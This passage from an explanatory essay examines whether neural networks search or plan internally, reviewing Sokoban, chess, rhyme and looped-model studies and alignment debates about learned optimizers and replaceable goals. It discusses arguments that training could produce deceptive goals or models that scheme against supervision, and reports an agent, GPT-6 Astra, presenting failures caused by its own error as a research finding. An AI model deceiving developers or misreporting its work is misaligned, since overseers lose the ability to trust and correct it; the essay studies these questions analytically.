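| The same mechanism plans in other tasks | Not shown | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

These differences affect which cases count. Hanna and Ameisen's main example of planning, "an accountant", can't meet Nainani and colleagues' criteria if "accountant" directly follows "an", because there are no words in between. Some of the programming cases might not meet Hanna and Ameisen's second condition, because nobody tested whether the words in between made the later word more likely.

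A simple program could meet every requirement these studies set. Suppose it contains two finished lines for the carrot poem, one ending in "rabbit" and the other in "habit". When it reads the first line of the poem, it stores "rabbit" in memory, then prints the line that goes with that word. The final word is therefore in memory before the program prints the line. If a researcher changes the stored word to "habit", the whole line changes, and the new line suits its ending. Yet the program never compares the two endings, and it can only finish this poem.

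Language models don't work like this, since they can write lines that nobody has stored. The example shows only that the criteria test for preparation. A model could prepare for the first suitable word it finds and never consider another. This would be planning in these researchers' sense, but not search in the narrow sense.

### Do rhymes and other tasks share a mechanism?

The available evidence suggests that models use separate mechanisms to plan for different tasks. Hanna and Ameisen found that choosing articles and writing couplets work differently inside the Qwen-3 models. They think a model learns to plan for a task when planning improves its predictions enough to be worth the capacity it uses, so it learns to plan for common tasks first and develops "piecemeal planning abilities" instead of one mechanism for all tasks.

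Maar and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 2 9B. In four couplets, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of changing the rhyme. But the heads that carry rhymes contributed little when the model answered questions, and a different head seemed important for that task.

Jacopin identified the heads that carry rhymes in Llama 3.2 1B and found that none of those that recurred across rhymes were among the ten that matter most for recalling facts. This is weaker evidence, because recalling a fact such as the capital of France doesn't require a plan. A model could use one mechanism for all of its planning and another for facts.

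The circuits have a similar structure. In many cases, a feature for a later word activates other features that prepare for it. But different mechanisms can share a structure, just as two programs can each contain a loop. For addition, Lindsey and colleagues tested for a shared mechanism by changing a feature from one task and watching its effect in another, but none of these studies ran such a test for planning.

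Nainani and colleagues couldn't find a rule for when Gemma-2-2B plans and when it improvises. It switched between them on similar programming tasks, and even from one word to the next. This is hard to reconcile with a single planning mechanism that the model uses whenever a task requires planning. But Gemma-2-2B is a very small model, and Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger ones. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any these researchers examined, so they may share more of their planning between tasks.

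## Does more computation reveal search?

Researchers can run a network for longer without changing its input, goal or weights. If the network searches, it can use the extra time to consider more options or follow them further, so its answers should improve.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, treated improvement with more computation as one of three signs of planning. They trained the type of Sokoban network whose internals Bush and colleagues later examined. Many definitions of planning require a system to consider possible futures explicitly. Guez and colleagues asked how such a definition should apply to a network that imitates a planning program almost perfectly without doing so. They preferred a "behaviourist approach", which judges planning by how an agent acts.

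On this approach, a planner should handle a huge variety of new situations, because it computes its answers instead of recalling them. It should learn from fairly little data, because the rules of a game are often easier to learn than the value of every position. It should also benefit from extra computation time.

After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of new levels from the standard set. Its training levels had four boxes, but its performance fell by 3.5% on levels with seven. When it trained on 10,000 different levels, its success rate on new levels was 6.5 percentage points lower than on the training levels; for a smaller version, the gap was 33.5 points. To test whether extra thinking time helped, the researchers blocked the network's first moves for up to ten steps, so that it kept seeing the same board. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A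 simpler recurrent network did not improve.

The first two signs are weak evidence of planning. An ordinary network with no recurrence solved 96% of the standard levels, while ATreeC, a network with a tree search built into its design, solved 57%. Wide generalisation within one game therefore doesn't distinguish networks that plan from networks that don't. The test on 10,000 levels compared a larger and a smaller version of the same design, so size could explain the difference. The gain from thinking time is harder to explain by size, because the weights and the board stay the same.

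### Pacing to gain time

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) retrained the same type of network and studied how it uses extra thinking time. Six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, and the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps.

The extra time mainly seems to prevent hasty moves. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels the network solved with six thinking steps but not with none. Without the extra time, the network pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could make the level unsolvable. With it, the network placed the first boxes later and solved the level. Probes also showed its plan becoming longer and more accurate during the thinking steps.

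The network had also learned to gain time on its own. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, despite the penalty for each step. It could not stand still in the game, so walking was the only way to wait. The researchers recorded 13,702 of these cycles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level.

Several results suggest that the pacing has a purpose. On hard levels, the probe's reading of the plan scored 51% for accuracy when a cycle began, compared with 68% at the same point in levels where the network wasn't pacing. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 at other times. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps. The researchers also made the network wait, just before a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), by the same team,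 reports that this removed 82% of cycles. In at least 60% of levels, the network then took the same route as before for at least 30 steps.

Finally, they trained new versions with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more the networks stood still instead of pacing, while the total time they spent waiting stayed about the same.

This is strong evidence that the network uses the time to improve its plan, but it doesn't show how. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and choose the one with the highest value. They couldn't find a representation of a plan's value, and the benefit of thinking time didn't correlate with the number of positions that an A* search had to examine. When they later examined the network's internals, they found paths that grow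 and compete. The success rates alone fit a network that compares paths and one that repairs a single plan equally well.

The size of the gain is also hard to interpret. Most of the benefit from thinking time appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, and on medium levels it then slowly shrank. The researchers speculate that the network got better at judging when to pause. If so, the forced wait helped less because the network was already taking the time it needed, and the smaller gain was a sign of better planning.

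On simple but long zigzag levels, the network succeeds on boards up to 15 by 15 but fails on boards 16 by 16 and larger, no matter how many thinking steps it gets.

### Improvement without alternatives

Bush and colleagues call the gain from thinking steps planning-like because an agent capable of planning could use the extra time to refine its plan. That is true, but other processes can use extra time too. One ancient method for finding the square root of 2 starts with any positive number x and replaces it with the average of x and 2/x:

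x → (x + 2/x) / 2.

Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then about 1.4167, then about 1.414216. In three steps, the error falls from about 0.4 to about 0.000002. The method never has two numbers to choose between, and it can only find square roots, so it meets neither the narrow nor the broad definition of search.

The square root of 2 is a fixed point of this rule, so the rule leaves it unchanged. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes neural networks that similarly run the same layers again and again. In one design, the model stops when its internal state settles at a fixed point. In another, the stable states correspond to solutions. Such a model might compare alternatives along the way, but it could also refine a single answer, as the square-root method does.

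The maze network that fills in dead ends also needs more passes for larger mazes, although it never compares routes. Extra steps could have helped the Sokoban network only by giving it more layers to describe the current board, and a graph of success against thinking time would look the same if they had. The probes make this explanation unlikely, since they show a plan developing during those steps.

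### Searches that don't improve

A system can also search without improving when given more computation. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in a chess network whose forward pass can't run longer because it has a fixed number of layers. A* stops once it has found a shortest route, so extra time doesn't improve its answer.

Extra time can also be useless if the system is bad at recognising a good answer. Suppose a system makes n independent attempts at a problem, and each has a 5% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is

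1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is about 92% for 50 attempts. If the system has a perfect checker, it finds the right attempt and succeeds 92% of the time. If it picks an attempt at random, it succeeds 5% of the time, however many attempts it makes.

Most real checkers are somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of attempts are right, 94% are plainly wrong, and 1% are wrong but the checker rates them above a right answer. The system then succeeds only if its n attempts include at least one right answer and none of the misleading ones, which has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.94ⁿ.

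| Attempts | Random pick | Perfect checker | Checker fooled by 1% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 37% |
| 35 | 5% | 83% | 59% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 56% |
| 200 | 5% | over 99.9% | 13% |

With the flawed checker, success peaks at 35 attempts and then falls, because a longer search is more likely to find a wrong answer that the checker accepts. The system generates and evaluates candidates in the same way with 200 attempts as with 10. Someone who compared only 35 attempts with 200 would conclude that the system doesn't search.

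The attempts also have to be independent. A model that always solves 5% of problems and never solves the others averages 5% too, but 50 attempts at each problem don't improve its score.

Networks that repeat their layers can also get worse if they run for too long. Researchers call this "overthinking", and *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) cites work on preventing it. The decline doesn't show whether a network searches, because it could come from a bad evaluator or from an internal state that drifts beyond any that occurred in training.

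### Longer forward passes

When a language model does better with more computation, the improvement can come from inside a forward pass, from the text of its chain of thought, or from outside software that runs the model many times. We can infer little about the others from evidence of search in one of these places.

Most language models can't run a forward pass for longer, but some experimental ones can. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes several recent designs with a few opening layers, a block of layers that repeats, and a few closing layers. Developers can repeat the middle block as often as they like without adding weights.

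In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn, a model of this kind with 3.5 billion weights. They gave it 260 questions with four possible answers each and repeated its middle block 30 times. Because Huginn was trained with varying numbers of repeats, they could pass its internal state to the closing layers after any repeat and see what it would have answered if it had stopped there.

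One question says that starfish aren't fish, despite their name, and asks what they are classified as. At first the model gave the four answers similar probabilities. Then it favoured "fish", and later it switched to "echinoderm", which is correct. Cui and Ye counted a reversal whenever one answer led for at least three steps and a different one later led for at least three and was the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases with plausible wrong answers. In 52% of reversals, the model ended on the right answer. The answer it abandoned was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time. (Cui and Ye compare this with a chance level of 25%, but their figures cover only the three wrong options, which makes it about 33%.)

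The model also took longer on harder choices. When the wrong answers were plausible, its probabilities kept changing for 54% more steps than when they were obviously unrelated. When none of the options was right, it stayed uncertain throughout.

Cui and Ye conclude that the model searches and can notice and correct its mistakes. The reversals are real, and stopping earlier would have left some answers wrong, but a much simpler process could produce the same reversals. Suppose the score for "fish" stays at 2 because the word is so close to the question, while the score for "echinoderm" starts at 0 and rises by 0.5 at each step until it reaches 4. "Fish" leads for the first three steps, and "echinoderm" leads from the fifth. This counts as a reversal, even though the process never detects a mistake or rejects an answer.

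The question also supplied all four candidates, so the model didn't need to generate any. Nearly equal probabilities at the start could mean that it was considering every option, or that it hadn't yet worked anything out. Cui and Ye changed the questions but didn't directly change the model's internal activity, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. They also report that cases with a reversal were 34% more accurate than cases without one and attribute the difference to the revision, but the two groups contain different questions.

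*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) describes an experiment that did intervene on the models' internal states. The models had to follow a chain of links through a graph, a set of points joined by links. The researchers made pairs of problems that differed in the links at one distance along the chain. They ran a model on both problems, copied its internal state at a given step from the first run into the second, and recorded whether the second run then gave the first problem's answer.

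In one design, the effect of a copied state depended in an orderly way on the step and on how far along the chain the changed connections were, but the pattern was less clear in a second design. The first design also kept its performance when the researchers varied the number of steps from five to seven, while the second did badly with five. The researchers suggest that the first design may carry out a "soft" forward search. The experiment is better evidence that the model works through the links in order than that it compares options, because a model could follow one link after another without considering any other route.

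### Filler text

Developers can also give an ordinary language model more computation by adding meaningless text, such as a row of dots, before its answer. The model runs its layers at every dot, and the answer can draw on the results. The model processes all the dots in parallel, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so the dots don't allow a longer sequence of steps, as a repeated block does. They do allow more parallel computation, which might suit a search that scores many candidates at once.

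An early study found that commercial models gained nothing when dots replaced their chain of thought. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that filler text improved more recent models' accuracy on several tasks, including systems of equations, even though nobody had trained them to use it. Accuracy rose with the amount of filler, then levelled off, and fell when the filler was very long.

It is unclear how the models use the filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that the size of the gain depended on the filler, and that different models did best with different fillers. Each filler was the same for every question, so it couldn't have contained hints. But adding text also changes the position of everything after it and what the model attends to, so the paper does not attribute the gain to extra computation alone. Solving a system of equations also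 doesn't require search, since a model could use any extra computation for elimination.

### Search in the chain of thought

A search can be easy to see in a chain of thought. A model asked for the shortest route from Birch to Dale after the flood might write that the route through Alder and Cedar is 40 + 50 + 40 = 130 km and the route through Cedar alone is 30 + 40 = 70 km, then choose the second. This text contains two candidates, a score for each and a choice. Each forward pass may have only recalled a distance or added two numbers. If the answer depends on this text, the model as a whole searched, even if no single pass did.

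That condition matters because a chain of thought doesn't always reflect what determines a model's answer. One way to check is to change the text and see whether the answer changes. When Okcu and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B borrowed reasoning, the model usually made the move that reasoning called for, so the text affected its choice in at least that case.

A longer chain of thought can also help without any search. A model that multiplies 347 by 86 may do better if it first writes 347 × 80 = 27,760 and 347 × 6 = 2,082, then adds them to get 29,842. The extra text holds intermediate results, and the model never considers an alternative. Better answers from longer reasoning are therefore not enough to show search. A researcher also has to check whether the text contains options that the model rejects, and whether changing how the model evaluates them changes the answer.

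Models that reason in writing seem to explore more widely. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a study in which 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Reasoning models produced a wider range of ideas than models without written reasoning, which kept producing similar ones. No model proposed that an effect might not exist unless prompted to, whereas human scientists did so more freely.

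A wide range of ideas shows that a model can generate candidates, but not that it compared them. Reasoning models also differ from the others in their training, not only in how much computation they use. Models seem to be worse at evaluating ideas than at generating them. Evans reports that automated judges, including the best current models, agreed only weakly with the experts about which ideas were good. A model that judged its own ideas this way would be like the system with the flawed checker.

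Cui and Ye suggest that a chain of thought may describe only part of a search inside the network. This is speculation, because the model they studied answered without writing any reasoning.

### Search in outside software

Software that runs a network many times and keeps the best result counts as search under any definition that requires candidates and evaluation. AlphaZero's tree search is one example, and Guez and colleagues give another from Sokoban. A large recurrent network playing on its own solved 80% of the hardest levels in less than 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a much smaller network solved 94%, but took ten hours. The tree search used more time and solved more levels because programmers had built a search around the small network, so we can't tell from its success whether the network itself searches.

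The Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 raises the same issue on a far larger scale. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and whether a smooth flow can break down had been an open question for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 AI agents working at the same time found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

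This was plainly a search, because the candidates, evaluation and selection are visible without looking inside a network. OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite, and encouraged them to try different approaches. It later used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the finished proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

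The result doesn't show what happens in a single forward pass, and we can learn little about that from the size of the effort. Suppose 10,000 independent attempts each have a one in 10,000 chance of success. Any single attempt is almost certain to fail, but there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and a perfect checker would identify it. The real agents, by contrast, exchanged 2.7 million messages and built on each other's results while they worked on the problem. Each agent may also have searched a great deal within its own reasoning, or even within each forward pass, but we can't tell from the number of agents and hours whether it did.

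The effort also did not isolate the effect of extra computation. Partway through, OpenAI replaced the model with a version that had trained for longer. It moved agents from other problems and gave them a solution to a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, that nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours. Any of these changes could have helped.

### Settling for a first attempt

Models don't necessarily explore this widely when they work alone. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). One weakness in research tasks was that the models relied on their first attempts.

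Epoch's finding doesn't contradict the Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI's system had different agents try different approaches, and a proof can be checked step by step. In Epoch's tasks, the model had to judge without such a check whether its work was good enough. The finding also doesn't show that the models never search, because a first attempt can result from a long comparison of options in the chain of thought or inside the network.

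*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models in an earlier round of the tests. Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, when its own error had caused them. More runs with the same limit would only have added apparent support for the false finding.

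Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave agents the harder research problem of inventing a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents could run experiments and measure the results. Their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

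## How the same evidence is claimed by both sides

People who agree about how a network behaves can still disagree about whether it searches. This happened in 2022 in the comments under *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, where Ivan Vendrov argued that training doesn't favour search. One commenter objected that search is central to what humans can do. The commenter pointed out that people can build steam engines without generations of breeding better steam-engine builders, and doubted that a bundle of heuristics could do the same without a long history of trial and error. Vendrov replied that humans owe their success mostly to language and imitation, which let them accumulate knowledge and coordinate, and that individual humans aren't especially good at searching.

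They then discussed AlphaZero. With its tree search on, the program considers tens of thousands of positions before it moves, and nobody disputed that this is search. They disagreed about whether the network searches on its own. Vendrov expected that it doesn't, but was unsure, and thought it might still fail in the ways a search does because training had taught it to imitate the results of one. The commenter was certain that it does, and thought it was probably the clearest example among the systems of the time. Neither mentioned any measurement of the network's activity.

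The commenter then wondered whether they were using different definitions. If Vendrov meant literally going through solutions and picking a good one, the commenter had no objection to the word, but didn't think it mattered much for alignment whether networks learned to do that. Vendrov agreed that the disagreement was probably about definitions, but meant a system that behaves, especially in situations unlike its training, as if it were going through solutions.

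Vendrov's post defines search as a process that evaluates several candidates, but the comment changes the definition to one based on behaviour. A network that imitated AlphaZero's tree search well enough to make the same mistakes in strange positions would count as searching under the comment's definition, but might not under the post's.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* can't settle this dispute, because people read that paper differently too. Its definition requires a process that searches through a space of possibilities, but Wentworth told Vendrov that the paper's arguments concern general problem solving.

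Vendrov also noted that Hubinger was asking a different question. Hubinger had argued in a post that if search is the smallest circuit for some task, someone can construct a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. Hubinger wanted to know whether penalising computation could rule out deception completely, while Vendrov wanted to know what training usually produces. A single network that searched would matter a great deal for Hubinger's question but very little for Vendrov's.

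### What look-ahead says about search

One commenter similarly took Jenner, Kapur and colleagues' evidence of look-ahead in Leela's chess network as evidence of search. The team hadn't tested whether the network compares lines of play, but the commenter couldn't see why a network would learn to follow a line except to compare it with others.

Someone else answered that chess players use "line" for a sequence of moves that are hard to interrupt, such as recapturing a piece or moving out of check. Leela's network normally works with a tree search, which does the exploring. The network can help by recognising promising lines on the board without comparing them. The first commenter pointed out that few moves in chess are truly forced, but withdrew the claim that the paper was evidence of search.

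The withdrawal probably went too far, because look-ahead is still some evidence of search. The reply explains how a network could learn to look ahead without searching, which weakens the evidence. But a network that compares lines has to represent where they lead, and many networks that don't compare lines would have no such representation.

Playing strength is even harder to interpret. In the post by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner recalls hearing that the language model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played chess so well that it plausibly needed some internal search. In another discussion, a player rated around 2000 said that Magnus Carlsen's advantage comes from searching much further ahead. Someone replied that Carlsen would also win at bullet chess, where players have almost no time to think, and that in December 2024 he was ranked first in the world at blitz, another fast form of the game. But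 fast players, and networks without a tree search, might still search very quickly.

That may be true, but it makes playing strength useless as a test for search. If strong slow play shows search and strong fast play shows hidden search, no level of play could be evidence against search.

### OpenAI's reasoning models

Rohin Shah argued that search is less efficient than heuristics, so training would be unlikely to produce a search whose goal researchers could find and replace. Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, later called this argument ironic in light of OpenAI's o-series, the company's first reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering.

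Ruthenis said the inefficiency argument applies to babble and prune, the trial-and-error kind of search. Wentworth had assumed a more efficient kind, which works down from constraints, when he proposed to "retarget the search". Ruthenis accepted that there were good arguments against retargeting that kind too, since a network's learned algorithms may be very messy, but didn't think inefficiency was one of them.

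Developers also seemed to be betting on the inefficient kind of search. The o-series appeared to use extra computation for something like babble and prune. OpenAI had spent around a million dollars on computation to score well on some benchmarks, and people were discussing spending far more. If this approach worked, many of AI's abilities would come from an expensive search whose evaluator is easy to replace. The evaluator might be the model's own judgement of whether it had met the target in its prompt, or a separate program that checks proofs.

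Shah stood by the original claim. Shah had expected for years that the first powerful AI systems would be expensive to run, so was not surprised that they gave better answers when they thought for longer. But this is far from showing that a model has an explicit internal goal that researchers could replace. Shah seriously doubted that the first AI systems to transform the world would have such a goal, and was uncertain about a much later superintelligence.

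Ruthenis also thought institutions might eventually pay billions for a single run if scores kept rising with computation. Shah found that hard to believe, and replied that the million dollars had paid for many runs costing thousands each. The same total could be spent on many short attempts or one long chain of thought, so it doesn't show how much the model searches in any one run.

Ruthenis argues most convincingly that search can be worthwhile even when it takes a lot of computation, so heavy computation alone doesn't prove that AI systems won't use it. The work of about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem has since made this hard to deny. But Shah's claim was about what training puts inside a network, and a successful search carried out in text or outside software doesn't refute it. Shah also doubted that the more efficient kind of search could be redirected to a new goal, because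 training would make its heuristics specific to the old one. After rereading the earlier thread, Ruthenis accepted that Shah had already dealt with that kind of search.

Ruthenis also raised a possibility that could make search harder to see. Developers might let a model explore many branching lines of thought and then train it to reach the same results in a single line, repeating the process to handle harder problems. AlphaZero's network learned in much the same way, from the results of a tree search. Vendrov and the commenter couldn't settle whether a system that imitates the results of a search also searches, and the same question would apply to a language model trained this way.

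### Is a new prompt a new goal?

Shah agreed with Ruthenis that people could redirect near-future systems by changing the prompt or the evaluator, and added that this was already true of any chatbot. They disagreed about whether this ability supports Wentworth's proposal.

One argument for counting this as general-purpose search is that the prompt is a small, separate part of the system, and changing it alone can redirect everything else. Suppose a model lists three routes from Alder to Cedar and picks the shortest. If the user asks for the cheapest instead, the model can score the same routes by their tolls. The procedure stays the same while the goal changes, which is what retargetability means.

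Shah questioned when the proposal would be useful. If changing the prompt still works on a superintelligence, then alignment wasn't a problem. In that case, models never learned to scheme or to exploit mistakes in how people supervise them, and nobody needs to find and replace an internal goal. Shah considered this scenario plausible, but people discussing whether an alignment plan would work generally assume that there is a problem for it to solve.

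Suppose the model had learned in training to prefer routes past a particular petrol station. Asked for the cheapest route, it might leave a route off its list because it avoids the station. The new prompt would change how the model scores the routes it lists, but the preference would still decide which routes it lists. Wentworth's proposal is meant for cases like this, so success with ordinary prompts is weak evidence that it would work. A new prompt retargets the search that the user can see, but it retargets the model only if the model has no other goal, which the user can't find out from the prompt.

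### Good news or bad news?

People who agree that a network searches could still disagree about whether to worry. Hubinger and colleagues fear a network that searches competently for the wrong thing, so finding a search would make them more concerned. The same finding would make Wentworth's proposal more promising, because it needs a search whose goal researchers can replace.

Vendrov sees the absence of search as good news, but labels this part of the post speculative. If most of the danger comes from search and planning, small, readable programs aren't necessarily safer than large, unreadable networks. Vendrov thinks the short search programs that people like to write are more likely to fail catastrophically in new situations. An AI agent trained as a single network might therefore be safer than an AI tool that writes ordinary programs for people to run.

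Vendrov points out that short programs can be very hard to predict. One example takes a whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. This takes 10 steps starting from 26, but 111 steps starting from 27, with the number climbing as high as 9,232 along the way.

Vendrov's conclusion depends on search being the main source of danger, and Vendrov acknowledges in a footnote that this is unclear. In a sufficiently capable system, control could be just as lethal. The absence of search would also be a problem for anyone relying on Wentworth's proposal, because there would be nothing to retarget.

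Other people care about search for reasons that have little to do with goals. One critic of the chess work, who interpreted the evidence differently, saw the question as a crux for whether language models could reach human abilities without new algorithms.

Someone can accept that networks optimize internally without becoming much more worried. One writer had argued that it would be extremely hard for a neural network to run an explicit optimization algorithm inside itself, and later accepted that a paper had refuted this. But the writer didn't think the paper showed that such an algorithm produces most of a transformer's output. Internal gradient descent aimed at good predictions also sounded much less dangerous to the writer than an all-purpose planner.

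### Do networks have internal goals at all?

People who fear a hidden goal and people who hope to replace it both assume that a network has a goal somewhere inside. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue against expecting one. They were responding to the argument that training will probably produce a deceptive goal, because far more possible goals would lead an AI to deceive its developers than would make it honest. In that argument, training fills a slot in the network with a goal drawn from a large set. Belrose and Pope call the belief in such slots goal realism. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that a statement about a system's goal is a summary of how the system tends to behave.

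One reason they give is that a separate module for goals would be inefficient, since a network trained as a whole for a task usually does better than one assembled from reusable modules. They also argue that an internal symbol for a goal needn't correspond to anything in the world, because training only has to produce a system that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet.

Belrose added in a discussion with Wentworth that the formulas used in training act directly on behaviour. In REINFORCE, a basic method of training by reward, the change to the weights θ after action a in situation s is

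Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a|s),

where R is the reward, π(a|s) is the probability that the network gives to the action, ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that increases this probability fastest, and α sets the size of the step. A positive reward makes the action more likely and a negative reward makes it less likely. The formula has no term for an internal goal.

The training objective has no term for search or any other internal mechanism, but networks can learn such mechanisms anyway. The Sokoban network learned by trial and error to grow paths from boxes and targets, although nobody rewarded it for representing paths. Wentworth made a related point about modules, noting that evolution selected whole organisms, yet they ended up with separate organs. He also thought that psychologists had good reasons for abandoning behaviourism, which explained people by their behaviour alone, and that the same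 reasons would apply to language models. Belrose disagreed on both counts, and thought the case for behaviourism was much stronger for AI than for humans.

The Craftax experiment, which found no common place to write in a new goal, is the closest thing to a test of Belrose and Pope's view. It mildly supports them, though it covered only one small agent in one game.

Belrose also doubted that search and danger go together. In Belrose's view, networks that search internally are almost always harmless, and a system can pursue power and resources to reach its ends without searching internally. Wentworth agreed with the second claim. The first seemed acceptable to Wentworth for some weaker notion of search, but doubtful for general-purpose search.

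### Can today's networks tell us about later ones?

In late 2023, Ruthenis argued that AI systems at the time provided almost no evidence about how hard it would be to align much more powerful ones. The traditional fears concern agents that model the world and pursue goals as flexibly as humans do, but with more processing power and different values. Optimistic researchers were studying whatever systems existing training methods produced. Ruthenis thought that treating the two as the same kind of system required a strong claim about how intelligence works. If they are different, a language model's good behaviour is little evidence of how the feared agents would behave.

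Wentworth took a similar position on search in the discussion with Belrose, doubting, with low confidence, that general-purpose search makes networks with current designs more compact. This was one reason Wentworth expected most of the extreme risk to come from importantly different future designs. Someone with this view can accept that many attempts to find search in today's networks have failed and still be just as worried.

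The argument is reasonable, but if a failure to find search in a chess network isn't evidence about future systems, then a success isn't either. If someone dismisses the failures but cites the successes, no result can count against the worry.

Ruthenis's use of the o-series against Shah is consistent with this rule, because one working example is enough to refute a claim that search always takes too much computation, whereas it takes much more to show that future systems will share a property of current ones. The age of the argument is a problem, however. Wentworth thought in 2024 that language models could do general-purpose search by writing out their thoughts, as AutoGPT-style agents did, but that this didn't work very well. Such agents now solve famous mathematical problems, so anyone who still says that current systems are too different from the feared ones needs to say what current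 systems lack.

### Which tests have networks passed?

The table below shows how the main cases do on the four tests. "Passed" doesn't mean that the network searches, because processes other than search can pass each test except a strict version of the first. A network that handles only one game or one kind of puzzle fails the generality test here, though someone who counts a narrower range of tasks as general could disagree.

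| Case | Generates and evaluates candidates | Goal can be replaced | Solves many kinds of problem | Improves with more computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's chess network without tree search | Untested: Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead but didn't test for a comparison of lines | Untested: the experiments kept the goal of winning | Failed: it only plays chess | Untested: it has a fixed number of layers |
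| Sokoban network | Passed weakly: paths compete, but mostly on which connects first | Untested: edits changed the route, not the goal | Failed: it only plays Sokoban | Passed: extra steps help it solve more levels |
| Maze network that fills in dead ends | Failed: it appears to remove dead ends without comparing routes | Passed for one kind of goal: connecting two marked squares | Failed: it only solves mazes | Passed: larger mazes need more passes |
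| Maze network that looks for cheese | Untested: the experiments studied where it goes, not how it finds the way | Failed: edits moved the target but didn't change its kind | Failed: it only moves through mazes | Untested: the experiments gave it no extra steps |
| Craftax agent | Untested: the probes looked for goals, not options | Failed: the new behaviour came from copies trained on the new goal | Failed: it only plays Craftax | Untested: the experiments gave it no extra steps |
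| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing couplets | Untested: it represents two rhymes, but nobody has shown that it scores them | Passed weakly: researchers swapped one familiar rhyme for another | Untested: nobody traced the rhyme mechanism to other kinds of planning | Untested: the experiments didn't vary its computation |
| Huginn, which repeats its layers | Untested: the questions supplied the options | Untested: the experiments gave it no new goals | Untested: it only answered multiple-choice questions | Passed: some answers became correct after more repeats |
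| Language models with a chain of thought | Passed when the answer depends on a written comparison | Passed for tasks in the prompt, but an earlier goal sometimes persists | Passed from outside: they handle many kinds of task, perhaps with separate mechanisms | Passed: reasoning models do better when they think for longer |

Of the 32 entries, 14 are "untested". The only case that passes all four tests is a language model that writes out its reasoning. Its candidates are in the text, so these results don't show that the model searches within a single forward pass.

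The column for extra computation has no failures. Someone who treats improvement with more computation as the mark of search could say that every network tested this way searches. That would include the maze network that fills in dead ends, which doesn't seem to compare anything. Someone who requires a replaceable goal could draw the opposite conclusion from the experiments on the cheese and Craftax networks.

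### How much a result should change a belief

Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a network does or doesn't compare candidates. The researcher plans to raise the score of an option the network has rejected and see whether the network then chooses it. This would happen in 80% of networks that compare candidates and 20% of networks that don't, so the result is four times likelier if search is present. If it happens, the probability of search becomes

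(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

If it doesn't happen, the probability falls to 20%. The experiment can raise the researcher's belief only because it could also have lowered it.

Now suppose the researcher loosens the definition, so that any network that improves with extra time counts as searching. If such improvement is just as likely in networks that compare nothing, the calculation becomes

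(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 50%.

Under the new definition, the researcher can correctly say that the network searches, but the probability that it compares candidates is still 50%. A reader who has the old definition in mind may think this probability has increased.

Something similar can happen when people infer goals from search. Suppose the result raises the probability of look-ahead from 50% to 80%. If one in four networks that look ahead has a goal that researchers could replace, and no other networks do, the probability of such a goal rises from 12.5% to 20%. Someone who used the 80% figure as the probability of a replaceable goal would overstate that probability by a factor of four.

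Two people can also draw opposite conclusions about risk without either making a mistake. Suppose both raise their estimate of the probability that a network searches from 50% to 80%. One thinks the network is dangerous with probability 60% if it searches and 20% if it doesn't. The other trusts the proposal to replace a searching network's goal, and gives 20% if it searches and 40% if it doesn't. The first person's estimate of danger rises from 40% to 52%, while the second's falls from 30% to 24%. Further evidence that the network searches would push their estimates further apart. To agree, they need evidence about what a search would do, such as whether anyone can replace its goal.

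### Working with a loose concept

Wentworth accepts that nobody understands general-purpose search well enough to define its mechanism rigorously. But Wentworth told Belrose that this doesn't mean the idea is confused or that arguments using it are wrong, because every science began without formal definitions.

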